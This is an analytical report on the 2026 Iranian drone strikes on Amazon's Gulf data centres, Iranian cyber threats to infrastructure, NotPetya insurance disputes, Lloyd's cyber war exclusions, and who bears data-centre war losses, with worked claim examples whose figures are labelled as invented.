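No public evidence shows that a cyber operation hit the Amazon data centres that Iran bombed. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 services failed and attributes the failures to drones. Fire, water and power loss are enough to explain them. Amazon said that nearby drone activity, not an internal systems failure, caused the Bahrain disruption later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

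This doesn't rule out a quiet intrusion. Hackers who only wanted to learn which customers used a building would have tried not to cause an outage, and Amazon might not want to publicise a breach of its own systems. But Iran's shifting explanations of the strikes give little sign that it knew which customers used the buildings.

Hacking could help an attacker justify a missile strike as well as aim it. If hackers had found an army's targeting software in one of the data centres, Iran would have had a much stronger argument that the building was a lawful target.

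Stryker, which runs some hospital software on Amazon's and Google's clouds, said the hackers had not affected those systems. In March 2026, Iran used both physical strikes and hacking, but against different companies in different countries. The IRGC claimed the strikes on Amazon, and the intelligence ministry ran the site that claimed the Stryker hack. Hackers are not known to have attacked the data centres struck in the Gulf or helped to choose them as targets, so those strikes do not show that the two threats have merged at cloud data centres.

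An attack that combined hacking with drones could still do much more harm than drones alone, because hackers could erase the copies of data in other regions that Amazon's Gulf customers relied on after the strikes.

### Warnings about infrastructure since July 2026

Most official warnings about Iranian hackers concern water and energy. *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems* (Poireault, 2026) describes a warning from American agencies about programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The agencies had warned about controllers made by Rockwell earlier in the year. According to InternetUA, the hackers altered the data that operators saw and, at one supplier, disabled processes that handled critical shutdowns and alarms. Machinery could then enter a dangerous state without anyone noticing.

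The agencies described attacks on water and energy suppliers, not on data centres, but said the threat could extend to any industrial control system exposed to the internet. Data centres use similar controllers for cooling and power.

Later that month, hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Curl reports in *FBI Issues Nationwide Warning After Suspected Iranian Hackers Targeted Water Systems* that the FBI issued a national warning after attacks in seven states. Iran was suspected, but investigators were still looking into its role, according to CBS News' *A brief timeline of Iranian cyberattacks on U.S. companies*.

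There is more agreement about CyberAv3ngers, which governments and private researchers have linked to Iran. Geller (2026) reports in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that the group has begun a new campaign against American and British utilities. Palo Alto Networks found that the group used to deface the computers that staff use to monitor equipment and now sabotages computers used for safety. Stephen N R reports in *From FBI chief to US jails* that Iran-linked hackers have also exposed sensitive data from American jails.

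On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that hackers have used AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The bureau did not identify the hackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so the warning is not evidence of an Iranian campaign. The state-linked examples in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) are Chinese.

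With these tools, a person sets a goal and the software plans the steps, runs the hacking programs and reads the results, often against many targets at once. CISA, the American cyber-security agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving them, but did not say how many break-ins succeeded. In its view, the tools make familiar attacks faster without changing the methods.

It is difficult to coordinate a hack with missile strikes when the hack takes months to prepare, as the one on Kyivstar did. Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group using one of the AI tools had, in several cases, gone from first targeting an organisation to privileged access to its cloud accounts in under three hours. The group had taken over accounts belonging to a software supplier, so those hours may not include all of the preparation, and gaining access is only the first step towards disabling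 a service. But if hackers can routinely get that far within hours, an armed force will find it much easier to time a hack to a strike.

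## NotPetya and the rewriting of war exclusions in cyber insurance

When a state's hackers damage a company far from the fighting, as Iran's did at Stryker, the insurer has to decide whether the loss came from hacking, which a cyber policy normally covers, or from war, which it normally excludes. The best-known disputes over this question followed NotPetya, the malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, and the two largest were settled. Meanwhile, insurers at Lloyd's of London rewrote the war exclusions in their cyber policies, and the new wordings are still largely untested.

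### How NotPetya spread and what it cost

The New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) describes how the NotPetya malware reached Merck, an American drug company. Companies in Ukraine use a program called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the government. By April 2017, hackers had broken into the developer's systems and hidden backdoors in the program's updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically, so it downloaded the backdoor with them.

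On 27 June the hackers released NotPetya, which encrypted data and left computers unusable. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. The malware displayed a ransom demand, and some victims paid. But according to *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, an article by Kennedys, a law firm that advises insurers, no decryption key existed, so paying could not recover the data.

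NotPetya reportedly cost more than $10 billion worldwide, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion. The shipping company Maersk declared a loss of $300 million, according to Security Affairs, and the food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million after losing 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops.

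### Merck's claim and the "hostile or warlike" defence

Merck claimed under 26 property policies rather than cyber policies, with up to $1.75 billion of cover above the first $150 million of losses. These were "all risks" policies, which pay for any physical loss they do not specifically exclude, and under their terms the corruption of data and software counted as physical loss. In August 2018, most of the insurers refused to pay. They cited an exclusion that applied in peacetime as well as wartime and removed cover when a state, its military or its agents took "hostile or warlike action".

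The insurers' consultants had concluded with high confidence that the hackers were very likely working for Russia. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm.

A trial judge rejected this in December 2021, and the appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve any ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, so the insurers could not rely on the broadest dictionary meaning of "hostile". The trial judge had also said that insurers had known about state hacking for years but had not changed the wording.

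The appeals judges also compared NotPetya with older cases. In Vietnam, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant and burned it down, and a court applied the war exclusion because the flare was part of a military operation. But a court did not treat a collision between two merchant ships in a wartime convoy as a war loss, because bad navigation caused it, even though the ships were sailing together only because of the war. The judges thought NotPetya was more like the collision.

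Kennedys says the trial ruling is wrong, because the exclusion does not list bombs or rockets either and nobody doubts that it applies to them. The firm also quotes a 2018 White House statement that NotPetya was part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine and showed its involvement in "the ongoing conflict". This weakens the appeals judges' description of the attack as wholly outside any armed conflict, as does the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. The rule about ambiguity is a better basis for their decision, because "hostile" could mean either "military" or merely "unfriendly", and the insurers had chosen the word.

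The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. The courts did not decide who had released NotPetya, and the appeals judges declined to say which cyber attacks the exclusion might cover. An insurer could still try to use the same wording to deny a claim for a hack that supported an invasion.

### How the Merck and Mondelez disputes ended

The Merck case initially involved more than 30 insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Eight remained by the time of the appeal, disputing about $699 million, or just under 40% of the total cover. The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed in July 2023 to hear their appeals. The parties settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.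 The court then dismissed the appeals in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024) without ruling on the exclusion.

Mondelez had a similar property policy with Zurich, which changed its position several times. According to a presentation by the lawyer Lori Masters (2022), Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, refused cover on 1 June 2018 under the war exclusion, and withdrew the refusal in July. Masters suggests that Zurich may have withdrawn it because it had publicly described NotPetya as ransomware. Mondelez sued later that year. The companies settled in 2022, near the end of the trial according to Cybersecurity Dive, and also kept the terms confidential.

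Both disputes concerned property insurance. Cyber insurance underwriters did not invoke war exclusions over NotPetya, according to the broker Brown & Brown's *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*. But the attack led them to review what those exclusions meant.

### The new rules at Lloyd's

The old standard war clause dated from 1938 and did not mention cyber attacks, as Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* notes. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association published four model replacements for cyber policies. It had spent more than two years drafting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023). They were not a reaction to the Merck trial ruling, which came 11 days after they were published.

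Lloyd's is a marketplace where many separate insurers, called syndicates, sell cover under common rules. On 16 August 2022 it told them that every standalone cyber policy starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude certain state-backed attacks. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) describes the requirement as covering "any" state-backed attack. The minimum was narrower, as Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) sets out. A policy had to:

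- exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless it already did so elsewhere;
- exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security;
- make clear whether it covers computers outside the affected state;
- set out a robust way to decide which state was responsible.

Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change. Some syndicates thought it uncompetitive because insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to follow it, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Many policies outside Lloyd's still use the 1938 wording or a close variant.

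So many versions appeared that Lloyd's sorted them into seven types. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from the market's chief underwriting officer, explains which types syndicates may use. Types 6 and 7 do not meet the 2022 requirement, and Lloyd's has been phasing them out. The other five are as follows.

| Type | State-backed attacks that the insurer does not cover | Lloyd's position |
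|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Allowed |
| 2 | Those that are part of a war, and any others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, but the insurer pays for losses outside the impaired state if the attack was not part of a war | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3, but the insurer also pays for losses outside the warring states if the attack was part of a war | Barred from January 2025, except as separate cover |
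| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but "impairment" depends on whether a state responds with force and on broad damage to infrastructure | Allowed |

### What the clauses exclude

The broadest model clause is the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), a type 1 clause. It removes cover for any cyber operation, including one in peacetime that affects a single company. Exclusion No. 4, a type 3 clause, is widely known, and the opening section on cyber risk and war risk lists its three exclusions.

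Because "war" requires physical force, two states that only hacked each other would not be at war, however much damage they caused. A civil war or rebellion can count as war. Spying by a state's hackers is a "cyber operation", because the term includes copying information. Under Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), copying information is not enough on its own to be a cyber operation.

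Outside a war, the test is a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or essential services, with no minimum duration, number of people affected or financial loss. Some insurers have added their own limit. Several of the approved wordings listed in the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) do not count an operation that affects only the insured company.

A hack that is part of a war does not have to cause major harm to be excluded. The 2023 text also excludes hacks in "the immediate preparation for a war". Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the original version of November 2021, had no such provision. The Viasat hack came about an hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so under the earlier text a policyholder could have argued that the war had not yet begun.

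Exclusion No. 4 contains an exception, or carve-back, for computers outside the state that suffers the major harm. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* is almost identical but has no carve-back. The carve-back depends on the computer's location, so it does not help a French retailer whose cloud servers are in the affected state. It also applies only to operations that are not part of a war.

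The drafters changed the attribution rule most. Under the 2021 version, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference and did not have to pay. The 2023 version no longer lets the insurer withhold payment while it waits for that decision. Both sides consider any "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a government's statement, and the insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies.

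Munich Re's attribution rule is closer to the old one. Attribution starts with the government of the impaired state. If that government has blamed nobody, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible. Other clauses, including the second version of the Lloyd's Market Association's Exclusion No. 4, have no attribution rule. An insurer that uses that version must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to deal with attribution.

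Losses from NotPetya might still be largely insured under the new Exclusion No. 4. If the attack did major harm to Ukraine's essential services but was not part of a war, the insurer would exclude Merck's losses on computers in Ukraine and pay for its losses on computers in the United States. If the attack was part of the conflict in eastern Ukraine, the insurer would pay for neither. The new wording makes the question clearer than "hostile or warlike" did, but the parties could still dispute the answer.

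### A hack of a cloud company during a war

Suppose country A is at war with country B, and country C is neutral. Hackers get into the software that a cloud company uses to manage its servers in B and wipe those servers with malware, which then spreads to the company's servers in C. An online retailer loses $4 million of sales that depended on the servers in B and $3 million that depended on those in C. The retailer's cyber policy covers losses from supplier outages up to $10 million and contains Exclusion No. 4.

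1. **Did a state direct the hackers?** If they were volunteers acting for themselves, this was not a cyber operation. The insurer could still argue that the loss arose "indirectly" from the war, because the war provoked the volunteers. The retailer would reply that the separate rules for cyber operations would then have little purpose.
2. **Was there a war?** A and B were bombing each other, so there was, even if neither had declared it.
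3. **Was the hack part of the war?** If the servers in B ran its army's supply system and missiles arrived the same hour, the insurer has a strong case. If A's hackers were stealing card numbers to raise money, as they had for years, it has a weak one. If the hack was part of the war, the insurer pays nothing.
4. **If it was not, did it do major harm to a state?** Hospitals and banks across B may have stopped working for a week, or only shops and games may have failed for a day.
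5. **Where were the computers?** If B suffered major harm and C did not, the carve-back restores cover for the $3 million loss in C.

| What the evidence shows | Payment for the loss in B | Payment for the loss in C |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers acted alone | $4 million, unless the loss arose indirectly from the war | $3 million, with the same condition |
| A's hackers acted as part of the war | Nothing | Nothing |
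| A's hackers acted separately from the war and did major harm to B | Nothing | $3 million |
| A's hackers acted separately from the war and did no major harm | $4 million | $3 million |

The retailer would receive nothing under Exclusion No. 1 if A had directed the hackers, but it would receive $3 million under a type 4 clause even if the hack was part of the war.

Lockton reads the typical wording more generously. In one example, malware hits a company's offices in a warring state and spreads to its offices worldwide. Lockton thinks the losses elsewhere may fall outside the exclusion because they have no direct connection to the war. That is hard to reconcile with Exclusion No. 4, which removes cover for loss "arising from" a cyber operation that is part of a war, wherever the loss occurs. Lloyd's also classes clauses that cover such losses as a separate type, which it has barred. A retailer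 that relied on Lockton's reading could lose the $3 million.

The cloud makes several of these steps harder. The retailer may not know which country its data was in when the malware arrived. The cloud company has the best evidence of who broke in, but it is not a party to the policy and may not want to publish the details.

### The insurers' case and the policyholders' case

Insurers mainly fear that one attack could produce claims from many customers at once. For example, an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing the full amount. If hackers strike the companies independently, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If the threat is instead a single piece of malware with a 1% chance per year of hitting every customer, the average cost is still $100 million a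 year, but claims total $10 billion in the year it strikes. With premiums of $150 million a year and no other claims or expenses, the insurer would need 67 years to save that much.

Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that a study by the reinsurer's research institute describes "extreme cyber accumulation" as by definition too large for private insurers. Kennedys argues that insurers cannot model cyber war well enough to price it.

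These are good reasons to limit an insurer's exposure to very widespread attacks, but weaker reasons to make cover depend on who carried out the attack. Exclusion No. 4 would not apply if criminals released malware as contagious as NotPetya, but it would apply if a state's hackers disabled one factory as part of a war, even though an insurer could easily afford that claim. Turk acknowledges that attacks can be systemic without coming from states, and vice versa. Lloyd's replies that states may set out to disrupt whole countries, so their attacks are more likely to cause systemic failures. Limits on cover for "widespread events", which some approved policies offer, address the insurers' problem more directly because they do not depend on identifying the attacker.

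Policyholders object that the tests are vague. Simmons & Simmons asks how long a state's security must be impaired, and whether the exclusion still applies if the state recovers quickly. Lockton notes that the examples of essential services do not include transport or telecommunications, so insurers would have to decide case by case whether those count.

Attribution is the other main complaint. *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for “state backed cyber-attack”*, a note by the law firm Mallesons, calls attribution "fraught" and predicts disputes. The United States and its allies blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, and American prosecutors did not charge Russian officers over it until October 2020. A company that cannot pay its staff may not survive that long without a payout. Governments also have diplomatic reasons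 to accuse a state or stay silent, and those reasons are unrelated to a retailer's insurance claim.

The burden of proof gives policyholders some protection, because the insurer must prove that a state was involved and that the attack either was linked to a war or did major harm to a state. Lockton thinks this may be extremely difficult, but warns that gathering the evidence could delay payment even if the insurer fails to prove its case. Simmons & Simmons suggests that insurers may pay for emergency help in the meantime while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

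### What 2026 has tested

The July attacks on American water systems revived the debate about war exclusions. *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance’s war exclusion debate* (Snape, 2026) reports that several utilities switched to manual operation and that officials said drinking water was safe. Water is an essential service, but the attacks seem to have fallen well short of causing major harm to the state.

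That would not settle a claim under Exclusion No. 4, because the United States and Iran were fighting at the time. Steph Barnes, an analyst at the cyber-risk company Resilience, told Snape that the attacks were probably "tit for tat retaliation based on the kinetic conflict". If investigators confirmed that Iran was responsible and was retaliating for the fighting, an insurer could argue that the attacks were part of the war, however limited the harm. At the time of Snape's report, nobody had definitively attributed the attacks.

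A second case shows how long attribution can take. In August, American prosecutors unsealed charges against 17 people from Mabna, an Iranian firm, over intrusions at 144 American universities and at least 42 companies. They said the campaign ran until at least December 2017 and that many of the intrusions were for the IRGC. The indictment replaces an earlier one, so the authorities had blamed some of the hackers well before August. Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, says that intrusions at companies generally do not cause harm on the scale the exclusion requires, so victims of similar attacks would probably be covered. This is a fair reading for peacetime spying, but the same intrusion during the 2026 war could be treated differently.

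No public court decision has yet applied one of the new clauses to a cyber claim from the war with Iran. Lockton said it knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had denied because of a war exclusion, but one broker sees only part of the market and companies may settle quietly. Simmons & Simmons says an English court might be more willing than New Jersey's courts to apply a war exclusion to hacking, partly because insurers have since revised their wordings with cyber attacks in mind.

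Disputes that reach court can be about more ordinary terms. In November the car dealer Warren Henry Automobiles sued its cyber insurer, At-Bay, over losses from a ransomware attack on the carmaker JLR. *Luxury dealer sues At-Bay over $4M ransomware coverage gap* (Romero, 2026) reports that At-Bay accepted that there had been a loss, but the dealer says the insurer applied the wrong category of cover and so capped the payment at $1 million instead of $5 million. For a business that depends on another company's computers, the limit on cover for supplier outages can matter as much as the war exclusion.

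Insurers are extending these exclusions to new customers while again selling cover for some of the attacks they excluded. Rosanes (2026), in *Cyber-war exclusions spread through homeowners endorsements*, describes how the exclusions have spread to the cyber cover that Americans add to their home insurance. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported in August that insurers had started covering state-backed attacks again. Lloyd's allows its syndicates to cover attacks that are part of a war if they do so separately and explicitly, which makes it easier to see how much of the risk the syndicates have taken on. But Intelligent Insurer also found that the industry's biggest worry about cyber insurance had shifted from systemic risk to whether competition had pushed prices too low.

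## Who pays when a data centre is bombed

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf caused losses for Amazon, for the banks and apps that rented servers there, and for the people and businesses that depended on those services. Each could seek compensation from its insurers or its supplier. But most insurance excludes war, and most cloud contracts excuse the supplier when war stops a service, so they probably had to bear much of the loss themselves.

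### What each kind of policy covers

Wordings vary, but typical policies work as follows.

| Type of insurance | What the insurer pays for | Common exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Physical damage to the policyholder's buildings and equipment, and the income lost as a result | War, data, damage caused by hacking |
| Contingent business interruption, usually an addition to a property policy | Income lost because of physical damage at a supplier | The same causes, and suppliers too far removed from the policyholder |
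| Political violence and war | Physical damage from terrorism, riots or rebellion and, in the broadest policies, war | Hacking, power failures elsewhere |
| Cyber | Data recovery and lost income after a hack, often including a hack of a cloud supplier | War, some state hacking, failures of power grids and telecoms networks |

Kennedys' *Data centre fires are increasing risk for insurers* notes that property policies commonly exclude data, and recommends separate cyber insurance for it. Together, the two policies can cover a business after an ordinary fire, but after a bombing both insurers could refuse to pay. If a business kept its only customer records in Amazon's Bahrain region, its property insurer could refuse the claim because records are not physical property, and its cyber insurer could refuse it because the cause was war.

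Political violence insurance fills only part of this gap. Basic policies cover terrorism and sabotage but not war between states. Even the broader ones often exclude a war between any of Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Standard terrorism wordings in the London market also exclude hacking, so owners who want protection against both drones and malware normally need two policies. They also have to buy war cover early, because insurers raise their prices or withdraw once an attack looks likely.

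### What Amazon lost

A cloud company may lease its data centre from another business. Amazon, for example, owns some of its data centres and leases others. When a leased data centre is bombed, the landlord loses the building and its rent, while the cloud company loses its servers and sales.

Amazon's charge for the early damage to its data centres was probably below $447 million. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to American regulators for January to March, includes the charge in a line called "other operating expense (income), net". That line came to $447 million, up from $308 million a year earlier, and also covers other items, such as write-downs of other assets. The damage charge could have been larger than the total if income in the same line offset it. Amazon spent $43.2 billion on buildings and equipment in the same three months. The figures stop at 31 March, before Amazon lost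 a second zone in Bahrain.

Amazon also gave up revenue by waiving a month's charges for customers in both regions. Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) describes the waiver as highly unusual. Tech Newsday puts the waived charges at about $150 million, roughly 1.2% of AWS's average monthly sales that quarter. Amazon was still not billing customers there at the end of April, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Multiplying $150 million by the number of months since would overstate the cost, because most customers had moved elsewhere.

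Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* says that insurance did not cover the damage. It quotes Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher, but he was describing typical policies, not Amazon's. In its filing, Amazon warns that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for losses from many events, including armed hostilities. This general warning does not show whether Amazon had war cover or has made a claim. Amazon could afford to go without war cover, since the reported charge was probably no more than about 1% of its capital spending that quarter. A smaller company without such cover might not survive losing most of its data centres.

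### Whether Amazon could claim from Bahrain or the UAE

Investment treaties sometimes allow a foreign company to claim compensation from the country where it invested. The United States has had one with Bahrain since 2001. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* explains that, under Article 4, Bahrain must pay for war losses only if its own forces seized the investment or destroyed it unnecessarily. Bahrain does not have to pay for damage by Iran.

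But Bahrain must treat Amazon as well as it treats local companies and other foreign investors in a similar position. If it compensated a Bahraini telecoms company for war damage but not Amazon, Amazon could take the dispute to binding arbitration.

The United States has no such treaty with the UAE, where Iran hit two sites directly. Their 2004 trade agreement gives investors no comparable rights. Amazon might still have a treaty claim if it already held its UAE business through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the UAE.

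Investment treaties also commonly promise "full protection and security". In 1990 an arbitration tribunal held that this promise requires a state to take reasonable care, but does not make it liable for every loss. The tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a Hong Kong company that had lost a shrimp farm during a military operation against rebels. To win a similar case, Amazon would have to show that Bahrain failed to take reasonable steps against the drones, which would be difficult because the attacker was a much larger state.

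### What customers can recover from a cloud company

AWS's standard customer agreement has a force majeure clause, which excuses either side from obligations other than payment when something beyond its reasonable control prevents it from meeting them. Its examples include power failures, terrorism and war. The agreement also rules out claims for lost profits and generally caps Amazon's liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but these are usually confidential.

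Customers can receive service credits, which are discounts on later bills, when a service falls below its promised availability. For rented servers spread across several zones, AWS promises 99.99% availability, which allows about four minutes of downtime a month. If availability falls below 95%, the credit is the whole monthly charge. For example, if a bank pays $300,000 a month for servers that are down for ten days, availability is about 67% and the bank gets a $300,000 credit. If the outage cost the bank $20 million in income, the credit covers 1.5% of that loss.

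Amazon does not owe even this credit if a force majeure event causes the outage. When it waived the March charges, it probably gave customers more than its standard terms required.

A customer would have a better argument after a hack than after a missile strike, because a cloud company can rarely stop a missile but can patch software and restrict access to its cooling controls. If it had failed to do so, the customer could argue that the outage was within the company's reasonable control. The customer would still bear most of the loss because of the ban on claims for lost profits.

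### A bank without its cloud region for ten days

In this example, all the figures are invented. A bank runs its payments from one cloud region in a country at war. The region is down for ten days, and the bank loses $2 million a day, or $20 million in total. It has three policies, each with a limit of $20 million:

- **Property.** This includes income lost because of physical damage at the cloud company. It excludes war and hacking.
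- **Political violence and war.** The bank has paid extra to include income lost because of physical damage at the cloud company. The policy excludes hacking.
- **Cyber.** This covers hacks of the cloud company, but not the first 12 hours of an outage, which cost the bank $1 million. It contains the Lloyd's Market Association's Exclusion No. 4 and excludes failures of the public power grid.

| Cause of the outage | Property insurer pays | Political violence insurer pays | Cyber insurer pays | How clear is the result? |
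|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy drone hits the data centres | Nothing | $20 million | Nothing | Clear |
| Enemy missiles hit the power grid, and the data centres' generators run out of fuel | Nothing | $20 million or nothing | Nothing | Disputed, because the damage is at the cloud company's supplier |
| A state's hackers shut down the cooling without breaking anything | Nothing | Nothing | $19 million or nothing | Disputed, because the hack may be part of the war |
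| Criminals shut down the cooling in the same way | Nothing | Nothing | $19 million | Mostly clear |

The insurer pays the bank after the drone attack only because the bank had extended its war cover beyond its own branches and offices to include the cloud company.

After the attack on the grid, the insurer could argue that the policy covers damage at the cloud company but not at the power company that supplies it. McGuireWoods' *A New Risk Landscape for AI Infrastructure* discusses such arguments, using the example of a mine that damages an oil tanker, leaving power stations short of fuel and forcing a data centre to stop. The law firm, which advises policyholders, argues that cover limited to "direct" suppliers could be worthless when energy systems are so interconnected. This is a reasonable argument about how far cover should reach, but if the mine was an act of war, a property insurer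 could still refuse to pay, however close the link between the tanker and the data centre.

The state hack raises the question of what counts as damage. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (McGuireWoods, 2026) suggests that a loss of function may count as "physical loss or damage" when an operator has to shut down to protect its equipment. States have a similar dispute over whether a hack that breaks nothing is an "attack". The argument would not help this bank, whose property policy excludes hacking, but it might help one with an older policy.

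The bank's claim for the state hack therefore depends on Exclusion No. 4 in its cyber policy. To refuse the claim under that exclusion, the insurer must prove that a state was involved and that the hack was either linked to the war or caused major harm to the country. McGuireWoods expects some insurers to refuse claims by alleging state involvement without proof.

If the insurer proves that the hack was part of the war, none of the three policies pays, because the property and political violence policies exclude hacking and the cyber policy excludes war. The bank is still covered for bombing and for criminal hacking.

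### Losses further down the chain

A restaurant that takes card payments through the bank has even less chance of recovering its losses. Its direct supplier is the bank, whose buildings are undamaged. The data centre is the bank's supplier, and the restaurant's contingent business interruption policy may not cover damage to indirect suppliers. The bank's terms may also excuse it from liability for events beyond its control. If the restaurant loses $500 a day for ten days, its $5,000 loss may be smaller than its insurance deductible.

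Thousands of businesses could suffer losses of this size without making a claim. Insurance records would then show only a small part of what the outage cost.

### Prices, capacity and refusals in 2026

In August, Goldman reported that data-centre insurance was becoming much more expensive and sometimes unavailable. Joe Macejak of the broker Marsh said some clients were reconsidering projects and some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks. He also said technology companies that found cover could not pass all their risk to insurers. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that by September developers faced sceptical insurers as well as hardware shortages, permitting delays and angry neighbours. Tech Newsday reported that Pure Data Centre Group had paused its planned investments in the Middle East because of the uncertainty there.

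It is unclear how much of the higher cost comes from the war, because data centres are also becoming more valuable and many are being built in places with violent storms. Global Reinsurance, a trade magazine, cites the insurer MS Amlin's estimate that 51% of planned American projects are in states at high risk of tornadoes, large hail and strong winds.

Insurers are also offering more cover. The property insurer FM has arranged reinsurance that lets it cover some data-centre clients for up to $5 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches*. In July the broker Willis estimated that insurers worldwide could offer up to $15 billion for large data-centre risks, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). Swiss Re expects annual premiums connected with data centres to rise from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion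 by 2030. Demand is growing so fast that prices can rise even as cover expands.

Even $15 billion is less than the value of some campuses. *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (Delpuech, 2026) estimates the insurable value of a single campus at up to $20–30 billion. Traditional projects such as bridges and tunnels typically need insurance limits of $5–10 billion. Delpuech, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, expects companies to keep bearing much of the risk of lost income and destroyed computer equipment themselves.

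Willis thinks many companies may be buying more cover than they need. This is plausible for fires and tornadoes, which rarely destroy a whole campus, but less so for war, because an attacker can return to hit the remaining buildings. The $15 billion estimate is also for data-centre risks in general, and insurers may offer far less cover for war damage in the Gulf.

Gaps in insurance cover can also affect who is willing to finance new data centres. Delpuech suggests that lenders may prefer sites that their owners could credibly rebuild after a disaster. A company as rich as Amazon can build without a loan, but a smaller developer may need one.

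### How one attack can reach many policies

Insurers can also lose more than they expect because many of their customers depend on the same few places. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a study by the broker Howden, which found that 20 locations accounted for about 80% of the American data-centre floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail in the past ten years. Data centres in those locations earn about $16 billion a year, comparable to the size of the global cyber insurance market. Howden also counts war among the exposures that cluster in ways individual insurance programmes miss, and cites the strikes on Amazon.

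Suppose an insurer provides $200 million of war cover for a data centre. It also covers 50 businesses that rent servers there, each for up to $4 million of income lost through war damage at their cloud supplier. One successful drone attack could cost it $400 million, although its largest single policy is for only half that amount. (These figures are invented.)

The insurer may not notice this if different teams sell the policies, or if it does not know which data centres its customers use. That information is useful to both insurers and attackers because it shows how much harm one strike could do.

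War exclusions protect insurers from much of this accumulation, but they do not reduce the total loss, so customers bear more of it.

### Exclusions for critical infrastructure

An insurer can also refuse to pay for some outages without establishing who caused them. Many cyber policies exclude or limit cover for losses from failures of critical infrastructure, such as power supplies, telecoms networks and financial systems. Lockton Re (2026), the reinsurance arm of the broker Lockton, says that the industry has neglected these clauses while it debated war exclusions, and that their wording is inconsistent.

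Lockton Re modelled how much the clauses could matter in a year with losses that insurers would expect to be matched or exceeded only once in 50 years. Global Reinsurance reports a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 76% without the relevant exclusions and 61% with the broadest interpretation of them. For every $100 million of premiums, insurers would pay $15 million less in claims, a reduction of about 20%, and policyholders would bear that amount themselves.

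The broadest exclusions also meant that 27% fewer events caused insured losses. Lockton Re calls the results directional and says they will differ between insurers. They illustrate the effect of the wording and do not forecast any particular attack.

The wording of infrastructure exclusions matters for data centres because it is not always clear whether a cloud service counts as infrastructure. Insurers generally intend their cyber policies to cover cloud outages, but the exclusions do not always distinguish cloud services from telecoms networks. Governments are adding to the confusion by expanding their own definitions of infrastructure. Britain, for example, has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024.

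In the bank example, the result for a criminal hack is therefore only "mostly clear". If the cyber policy excluded "critical infrastructure" without defining it, the insurer might argue that the term includes the data centre. The bank would reply that the policy expressly covers cloud outages, and that reading the exclusion so broadly would remove most of that cover. The bank probably has the better argument, but it might have to go to court to recover its $19 million.

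### Proposals for public backstops

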